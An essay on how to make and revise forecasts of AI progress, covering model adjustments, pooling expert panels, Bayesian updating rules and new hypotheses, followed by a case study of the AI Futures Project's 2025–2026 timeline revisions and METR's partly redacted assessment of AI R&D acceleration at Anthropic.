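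Forecasters can check whether this has happened by asking what they would have published if the model had given a different date. Someone who would publish 2035 whether the model gave 2028 or 2045 has a forecast based on intuition, and the model only makes it look more rigorous. A forecast based on intuition is fine as long as readers are told that it is one. Intuition can also determine the model's own output, if the forecaster keeps changing parameters until the date looks reasonable. Readers will find that much harder to notice than an adjustment at the end.

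Forecasters should publish both the model's estimate and their final judgment, and explain any difference between them. The model's estimate alone would give readers a number the forecasters don't believe, but without it nobody can later tell whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

Recording both the model's forecast and the adjusted one also shows whether the adjustments help. In August, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's forecast of December 2028 for superhuman coders. Less than three months later, Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that happens, superhuman coders will probably also exist before December 2028, and moving the forecast to 2030 will have made it less accurate.

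### Expert panels and forecasting crowds

A panel of experts may know about obstacles or shortcuts that no model includes. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that groups of skilled generalists can match or beat experts on well-specified questions. They also say that long-range predictions have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when people made them, though the evidence for this is limited. Metaculus forecasters have not followed that pattern. Between 2020 and early 2026, their median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033, so the predicted wait fell from about fifty years to about seven.

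The usual way to combine a panel's forecasts is to average them, as Grace and colleagues did with their survey of AI researchers. The average can be too cautious. If every member is well calibrated but knows something the others don't, their combined information justifies a more extreme probability than the average. Some forecasters correct for this by *extremizing*, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

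Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, extremizing with a power of 2.5 gave no consistent improvement over plain geometric pooling. Starting from the ordinary average, giving recent forecasts more weight improved scores more than switching to a geometric pool did.

Extremizing looks like a poor choice for long-range forecasts of AI, because the members of a panel have mostly read the same research and may also be overconfident. *Forecast combinations* cites work showing that an average of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. An ordinary average therefore seems a sensible default, with less weight on old answers, which in late 2026 means answers from before METR's November report.

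Before combining a panel's forecast with a model, the forecaster should check that both concern the same milestone and conditions. The panel's forecast reflects its opinion about which hypothesis is true, so it shouldn't be added to the mixture as a fourth hypothesis. Suppose a panel gives the 1,000-fold improvement a 25% chance by 2040, compared with the forecaster's 42.2%. If the panel accepts the chances of success under each hypothesis and the 0.2 weight on stalled growth, it must give fast growth a weight of about 0.17 instead of 0.4. The forecaster can then ask the panel why it thinks fast growth is so unlikely. If neither side persuades the other, the forecaster can publish the average, 34%, along with both original figures.

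### Unknown errors in both directions

If we don't know what a model has left out, we can't tell whether the missing factors would make the technology arrive sooner or later. Many people nevertheless treat possible mistakes in a model as a reason to expect a later date. Halstead, for example, thought that unknown factors should move the median later.

Suppose a model's dates follow a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years. The forecaster then decides that the model could be much further off in either direction and doubles the standard deviation:

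| Milestone arrives by | Standard deviation of 5 years | Standard deviation of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 16% |
| 2035 | 16% | 31% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 84% | 69% |
| 2050 | 98% | 84% |

The median stays at 2040, but the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from one in 44 to about one in six. The model's unreliability is therefore no reason for officials to think they have more time to prepare.

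Real forecasts are usually lopsided, because a milestone can't arrive in the past but can be delayed for centuries. In August, Lifland and colleagues published Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder, with a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. Greater uncertainty stretches such a forecast much further into the future than towards the present, which makes the average date later but doesn't necessarily move the median.

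Forecasters can have good reasons to expect an error in one direction. Models often leave out obstacles, and big projects often run late. But models also leave out factors that would speed progress. Halstead's own list included both. Poor reliability might slow the growth of coding uplift, while companies were likely to spend more on data centres than the model assumed. When forecasters know which direction an omission biases the estimate, they should put it into the model or name it as an adjustment, and treat only the remaining error as unknown.

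Halstead made two such adjustments to the time between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The model left out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could shorten a long wait, so Halstead gave each simulated future a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. The model might also have missed steps that nobody can rush, so Halstead gave a quarter of the futures a minimum of six months. These limits narrow the forecast at both ends by removing some of the longest and shortest waits. Anyone who disagrees with the limits can change them and rerun the simulation.

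Past errors in AI forecasts don't settle the direction either. Correcting the *AI 2027* model moved its dates later, while most forecasts made between 2022 and 2026 underestimated how fast AI would improve. The November surprise was faster progress than expected, and if Naam's data from OpenAI and Google turn out to be typical, the next surprise could be slower progress.

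## Deciding in advance how evidence will change the estimate

A forecaster can decide in advance how much unexpectedly fast or slow progress would change the estimate. The forecaster with three hypotheses about growth gave a 42.2% chance that a technology would become 1,000 times better by the end of 2040. Suppose this forecaster plans to check at the end of 2028 whether the technology has become at least four times better in two years. Writing down in 2026 how each result would change the estimate will make it much harder to explain the result away in 2029.

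### Bayes' rule

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. *Bayes' rule* uses it to turn old odds into new ones:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Fast growth means roughly a doubling each year, so the chance of at least fourfold growth in two years is about 0.5. The forecaster puts that chance at 0.1 under slow growth, which usually gives only a doubling in that time, and at 0.02 if progress has stalled. Fourfold growth is therefore five times as probable under fast growth as under slow growth. The two hypotheses started with equal weights, so observing fourfold growth would move the odds of fast against slow growth from 1:1 to 5:1.

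With more than two hypotheses, it is easier to multiply each weight by the probability of the observation and divide by the total:

| Hypothesis | Old weight | Chance of fourfold growth | Weight × chance | New weight if it happens | New weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Stalled | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
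| Total | 1 | | 0.244 | 1 | 1 |

The chances of success by 2040 are still 90%, 15% and 1% under the three hypotheses. If fourfold growth occurs, the new estimate is

(0.2 × 90% + 0.04 × 15% + 0.004 × 1%) / 0.244 = 76.2%

If it doesn't, the same calculation with the chances of falling short (0.5, 0.9 and 0.98) gives 31.2%.

Holding the chances of success fixed is a simplification. A technology that is four times better at the end of 2028 must then improve by 58% a year to reach the target, compared with 68% for one that has only doubled. A good result should therefore also raise the chance of success under slow growth. Fixing these chances also keeps the estimate between 1% and 90%, however strong the evidence.

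### Why a predictable update comes too late

In 2026 the forecaster gives fourfold growth a 24.4% chance, so the two possible new estimates average

0.244 × 76.2% + 0.756 × 31.2% = 42.2%

The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the original estimate. If they averaged 50%, the forecaster would already have reason to believe 50% and should have published that.

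In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt imagine someone who says every Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain that Friday, then says 20% every Tuesday. Both forecasts are about the same Fridays, so they can't both be calibrated. Someone who always says 50% on Monday, then changes to 60% or 40% equally often after watching a television forecast, could be calibrated on both days.

The philosopher Carlsmith describes a similar pattern in AI. Each time a company releases a better model, many people who had not worried about the risks become much more worried. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But people who expected a better model, and knew it would worry them, should have been worried already.

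Forecasters may still be able to predict the direction of an update. In the growth example, the estimate will probably fall, because fourfold growth is unlikely. But it would fall by only 11 points and would rise by 34, so the two changes balance when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster whose estimate drifts down a little each year may therefore be updating correctly.

### An updating rule

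A complete updating rule names the indicator and the date for reading it, then gives the probability of each reading under each hypothesis and the estimate that follows. Asking only whether growth was at least fourfold wastes information, because it treats 3.9-fold growth the same as none. Here is a finer version:

| Growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Chance if stalled | Overall chance | New estimate |
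|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 times | 50% | 10% | 2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| 2 to 4 times | 40% | 40% | 8% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Less than 2 times | 10% | 50% | 90% | 42.0% | 16.1% |

Threefold growth now raises the estimate to 50%, when the cruder rule would have lowered it to 31.2%.

The main reason to choose these probabilities early is that people judge the strength of evidence badly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They found this both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Suppose a company demonstrates an impressive prototype, and the forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening under fast growth and a 50% chance under each of the other hypotheses. The estimate should rise only from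 42.2% to 45.7%, even if the prototype is in the news for weeks.

A rule with several indicators should give probabilities for combinations of readings, unless the indicators would be independent under each hypothesis.

The forecaster should also state what would invalidate a reading, such as a change in how people measure performance. If an unforeseen problem spoils the indicator, the forecaster can depart from the rule, but should also publish the estimate the rule gives.

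### Time without the milestone

A year without the milestone is evidence too, since the milestone could have arrived and didn't. Its effect on the estimate depends on the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard rate will stay at 5% a year. The chance that the milestone hasn't arrived after t years is 0.95ᵗ, which reaches one half after about 13.5 years. At the end of 2026, the median arrival date is therefore mid-2040.

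If 2031 ends without the milestone, the hazard rate is still 5%, so the median is still 13.5 years away, in mid-2045. The chance of arrival by the end of 2040 falls from 51% to 37%, because only nine years remain.

Under a constant hazard rate, the median recedes by one year for every year that passes without the milestone. This pattern, often mocked as "always twenty years away", is a bad sign only if the original forecast implied something else. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, Forecaster A's median should move from 2040 by only about a year, but Forecaster B's should move to after 2060. Under Davidson's base-rate formula, where each failure lowers the hazard rate, the median recedes by two years for every year that passes.

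### Forecasts that move too much

An estimate that keeps swinging up and down is suspicious even if nobody knows what the right estimate would have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They square each change in a probability and add up the squares. If the forecaster updates correctly and eventually learns the answer, the expected total is

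p(1 − p)

where p is the first estimate. This is also the variance of the final result, which is either 0 or 1. Because correct updates can't be predicted from earlier ones, their variances add up to the variance of the result.

One of their examples is the probability that two tosses of a coin will both be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, so the squared changes add up to 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

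The same calculation shows how informative an indicator is likely to be. In the growth example, the question about fourfold growth should account for about 15% of the total squared movement expected by 2040, and the version with three possible readings should account for about 24%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% too much on average, and those who moved theirs too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The probabilities from a website's algorithm for predicting baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, but only 1% too much when the researchers left out the smallest trades. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a survey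 of wage expectations and found about five times as much movement as there should have been.

The test can't establish much from one long-range forecast. For an estimate that starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25, and the simplest proof shows only that a total above 5 has at most a 5% chance. The estimate would have to swing between 25% and 75% more than twenty times to exceed 5. A more complicated proof lowers the limit to about 2, or eight swings. Denain and Steinhardt give a related limit that is easier to remember. A well-calibrated forecast that has fallen to 20% has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%.

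Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises his chances, so if he wins, the squares of these small changes sum to nearly zero, even though every update was correct.

The test also works only on the probability of an event by a fixed date, not on median dates, which can move later every year even if the forecaster makes no mistake. A team that wants others to check how it updates should therefore keep publishing its probability for the same year, such as 2040, alongside its current median.

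### Changes that aren't evidence

Forecasters also revise their estimates because they find a coding error, choose a different milestone or think of a new hypothesis. These changes may all be justified, but readers need to see them separately from new evidence about the technology. Suppose the growth forecast changes like this:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Published at the end of 2026 | 42.2% |
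| Coding error fixed: the chance of success under slow growth should have been 25% rather than 15% | 46.2% |
| New evidence: at least fourfold growth by the end of 2028 | 77.9% |
| Milestone changed from a 1,000-fold to a 500-fold improvement | 85% |

The evidence accounted for about 32 points of the 43-point increase, and the forecaster's corrections and choices accounted for the rest. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would think that events alone had doubled the probability.

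The forecaster should fix the error and recalculate the old estimate before applying the evidence, so that the update starts from the forecast the model should have given. For a new milestone, the forecaster should start a new series of estimates and continue the old series alongside it.

### A hypothesis nobody had listed

Bayes' rule can only move probability between hypotheses the forecaster has already listed. Suppose that early in 2028 somebody suggests that the technology will improve in rare leaps, with almost no progress between them. The forecaster had never considered this and had given it no weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the existing weight, so no evidence can raise it above zero. To give the new hypothesis any weight, the forecaster has to take some from the others, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much, or from which ones.

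The economists Karni and Vierø proposed keeping the weights of the old hypotheses in the same proportions, a rule they call *Reverse Bayesianism*. If the leaps hypothesis gets a weight of 0.2, the weights of fast, slow and stalled growth shrink to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. With a 70% chance of success under leaps, the estimate rises from 42.2% to 47.8%. The forecaster still has to choose the 0.2.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the old proportions should sometimes change. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, because a party would innocently explain what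 you saw.

The same can happen with technology forecasts. A forecaster may favour fast growth because test scores have risen sharply, and then realise that developers could have trained their systems on the test questions. This possibility should take more probability from fast growth than from slow growth, because it would explain the scores without fast growth.

Another approach is to reserve some probability from the start for "none of the above", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. A new hypothesis can then take its probability from the catch-all. Critics object that nobody can judge how probable a hypothesis is without knowing what it claims. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that people can make proper sense of a category containing everything they haven't thought of.

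De Canson (2024) replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that people often know something useful about the catch-all. Someone who gets a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may reasonably expect it to be neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without knowing what else it could be. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many successful theories turned out to be wrong can give "none of the current theories" a high probability.

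De Canson's reply is persuasive for technology forecasts, since forecasters can check how often earlier lists left out what happened. But they also need to estimate how probable each future reading would be if the catch-all were true, and they have little evidence for that estimate.

Philosophers have not settled on a single rule for changing beliefs when new possibilities come to light. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* finds that several arguments support the same way of responding to evidence but different ways of responding to new possibilities. It concludes that people have considerably more freedom in how they respond to new possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes first revising the set of possibilities and then extending one's beliefs to the new set.

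Adding hypotheses partway through can also remove a guarantee that ordinary Bayesian learning provides. Under certain conditions, a person who learns this way will eventually make the same predictions as the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that one proposed method for adding hypotheses loses this guarantee, and offers a version that keeps a form of it.

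Because so much is left to judgment, forecasters should record when they added a hypothesis, what weight they gave it and which hypotheses lost weight. They should be especially careful with a hypothesis designed to explain the latest data. It will fit those data well, so later data are a fairer test. Looking for a new hypothesis is still worthwhile when a result was very improbable under every one on the list, as the speed-up in AI progress was under all versions of the AI Futures Project's model.

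### Triggers for governments

Few officials will maintain a table of probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials set *reassessment triggers*, observable events that should make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, officials would need to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios.

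Both triggers are relevant, but neither is precise enough to use. The first doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed or how difficult the projects must be. The second may already have happened according to Kwa's model, but that is a calculation rather than a measurement. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the most informative data, such as how much of the code and experiment design comes from AI, belongs to the companies. They want companies to record this data in standard formats so that the companies could share it securely with regulators if governments later agreed on a system for that.

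Both triggers also move the estimate only towards earlier dates. If seeing an AI complete such projects by 2029 would make a short timeline more likely, then not seeing it must make a short timeline less likely. Officials who set only triggers like these may never move their estimates later, even after years of disappointing progress.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what such achievements mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use indicators to organise continuing assessment, and they think yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the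 late 2020s.

This is a good argument against deciding policy years ahead, but a weaker one against deciding in advance how evidence will change the probability. A government can commit to treating a result as strong evidence without committing to a particular law.

The first trigger could become a question with a deadline: by 1 January 2029, will an AI working without help complete at least 10 of 20 secret software projects that would each take a skilled engineer three weeks? Suppose officials think this has a 70% chance if AI will automate most desk work by 2032, and a 10% chance if it won't. If they start at 50% for automation by 2032, a success should raise that to 87.5% and a failure should lower it to 25%. They can then prepare plans for both cases before they know the result.

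## How one team revised its AI forecast from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has publicly changed its forecasts at least five times since it published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. During 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier. The team explained most of these changes, so readers can estimate how much of each came from new evidence about AI and how much from changes to its forecasting model.

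| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | The model gave December 2028; Lifland added time for unknown errors |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | Advanced AI in general | A bit later than in April | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | A new model |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 | The new model, plus time for errors and data shortages |
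| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | New methods, mainly coding uplift |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | The same |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | The same, with less confidence than the model |
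| November 2026 | All of them | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

### Later dates in 2025

When the team published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely year for fully automated coding, but some members expected it later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a story from The Guardian. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still put 60% on later years.

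In late 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. He added that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a bit later still.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated this as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was never going to arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He complained that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a myth. Marcus had criticised the scenario as fiction from the beginning, and had given it only a very small chance of coming true exactly as described.

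That last point is fair, but it applies to any story this detailed. Kokotajlo's post is poor support for the claim about Trump's second term. Even after the December revision, he gave an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029, which leaves a good deal of probability for earlier years.

The December revision also had little to do with AI slowing down. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model added five years to the forecast, mostly because the team had corrected its earlier model. AI Futures Project attributes only 0.6 of those years to time horizons having grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted.

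The headline milestone also changed, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder. A superhuman coder had to be as productive as a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and each had 30 copies, while an Automated Coder only has to replace the existing programmers. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to mid-2032 even though the target became easier, so the two dates understate how much Lifland's view had changed.

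### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April the medians moved about a year and a half earlier. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and the latest AI systems continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

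The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months each, that shortens the forecast by a little over six months, about a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's median. The reduction would be smaller in the full model, which usually makes later doublings faster. At least two thirds of the shift therefore probably came from measurements and how Kokotajlo read them, and the rest from an impression of one AI system.

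Lifland's shift is harder to measure because the April post gives the previous median as early 2032, while the December post had given mid-2032. Depending on which is right, the median moved by about a year and a half or by two years.

Kokotajlo had partly predicted the April change. In December he wrote that some private information pushed him towards earlier dates "in expectation", and that he planned to return to the question in one to three months. He already expected to move his forecast earlier when he did, so the update was predictable and came too late.

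The same December post named several signs to watch. Kokotajlo would move towards earlier dates if benchmark trends continued or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and towards later dates if revenue only doubled. He also wanted to refit the model to coding uplift, and perhaps rebuild it around uplift, once good data appeared. The team did so in August, which counts in its favour because it had chosen the indicator before seeing the results. But the post didn't specify how far each sign should move the forecast.

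The August medians were only about seven months earlier for Kokotajlo and five for Lifland, even though the team had changed its main method. Some of that shift may not reflect a new view of the technology, since the team had only then agreed that its dates assumed progress as fast as technically feasible.

### How closely reality followed the scenario

The team also compares real events with the predictions in *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70–90%. If the scenario places a step in April 2027, 24 months after publication, then at 65% of the pace it would take 37 months and happen in May 2028. At 70% it would happen in February 2028, and at 90% in June 2027.

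An outsider had reached a similar result in autumn 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially all the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, about one month late. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six months. That is 83% of the predicted pace, based on the predictions that were easiest to check.

The 65% figure for the pace of progress hides large differences between measures. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI was giving only 17% of the uplift that the scenario had predicted by then. The 65% mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. The revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% of the prediction, though a member of the team replied that it had since risen above the scenario's figure.

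The reply addresses the point about revenue but not the one about uplift. Uplift matters most here because the scenario's later events all depend on AI speeding up AI research. Even if AI systems matched the scenario's test scores perfectly, the rest of the scenario would fail unless they also sped up that research.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's new study that the acceleration caused by AI, which had been behind the *AI 2027* scenario, was now five months ahead of it. The overall pace could still be slower than in the scenario, because this estimate covers one quantity at one company, while the August figure combined many.

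### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data on test scores, training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

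The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Anthropic's unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, without a lasting change in its rate.

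Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably exaggerate the recent acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

After considering everything, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks where it is clear what counts as success.

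METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it. More direct evidence came from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model.

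A twelvefold gain in productivity can mean a much smaller gain in progress, because research also needs computing power. If research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.2, as in the earlier example using Kwa's equation, 12 times the labour makes research about 1.6 times as fast (12^0.2). People are also bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help, and METR itself considers the answers hard to interpret.

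METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its staff were not confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds about several possible bottlenecks as they learned more. They said their main estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. They also said it might be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently.

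### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's figures into a speed-up from AI of 1.7. Raising the total acceleration to the power of AI's share gives almost the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same formula shows how much the result depends on METR's two estimates:

| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
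| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Using the figure for all developers puts AI's contribution at about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year. The result is therefore surprising only if Anthropic's own history is the right comparison.

The team used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

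| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

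The last method applies Bayes' rule, with each simulated future as a hypothesis. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 in 100 runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small set of unusual runs in a model that the team thinks has failed. When the team also required the runs to match its estimate of 1.2 for May, the date moved later.

The November revision came mostly from evidence, chiefly METR's study, while the December revision had come mostly from changes to the model. The largest part of the December delay, about two years, came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Some of that change corrected real mistakes in the old model, but the team also chose a more pessimistic path for how much AI would help before full automation. If METR is right, that choice was probably a mistake.

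The November post also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The team published the post quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

### Relying on redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

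Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

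The argument about risk is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits from keeping the details secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

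Outside review still revealed doubts, absent from Anthropic's public documents, about whether the company had passed its early warning threshold. That threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic stated publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it allowed that it might already have passed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

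A forecaster can use a redacted study openly by treating it as testimony and estimating how much more likely METR would be to report this result if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader initially gave a 20% chance that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by at least 1.7 times. If METR would report such a result 70% of the time if true and 15% of the time if false, the probability rises to 54%. A reader who started at the same 20% but trusted METR less, using 50% and 30% instead, would reach only 29%. Both readers can explain exactly where they disagree without seeing the redacted pages.

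Recalculating the forecast without the hidden evidence also helps. Two of the team's methods don't need METR's estimate. The one based on reported uplift gives mid-2028, and the one based on Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, so METR's study doesn't seem to be the only support for an early date. But both methods rely on information from Anthropic or its staff, so they offer little protection if the company is wrong about itself.

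A transparent forecast can therefore include evidence that outsiders can't see, as long as readers can remove it or weight it differently. The November post partly meets this standard, because it names METR's study as the biggest influence and shows the result of each method. The forecast would be easier to judge if each forecaster had also given the date they would have predicted without the study.

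The companies still mostly decide how much access outside evaluators get. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, but says this arrangement is far less rigorous than the independent examination of banks. More access would give METR better evidence for its judgment, but the public still couldn't check that evidence if Anthropic could redact it.

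### Whether the update came too late

Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are closer to the truth but that the revision should have come months earlier. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly how fast they were moving. About six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for another Anthropic model had put the acceleration in test scores at about 1.7, not far below METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find, and suggests that many were correcting an earlier failure to update.

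Waiting for METR made sense because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position gains from appearing to pull ahead. Confirmation from an outside group makes the company's claim more credible, especially after the group has ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

But someone who doubts a source should usually still update on it, only by less. If AI's share was 80%, a total acceleration of 1.7 already implied a speed-up from AI of about 1.5. In September, even someone who gave Anthropic's figures only a 50% chance of being right should have moved somewhat towards earlier dates. So the team probably should have made some of its November revision earlier, although its August forecast couldn't have used the Opus 5.5 estimate, which came later.

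Mowshowitz also worries about overreaction. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but thinks some people have begun to treat it as the default. He wants plans that would work in 2027 but would not fail if the predicted events took longer. Mother Jones found that most people worried about extreme risks from AI still expect them to be a few years away.

### Slower gains in real work

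Naam's objection to tests that favour tidy tasks applies to the trends the team extended. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completes with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam says the gap is widening. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had to build their models before such data existed, but thinks they should use it now.

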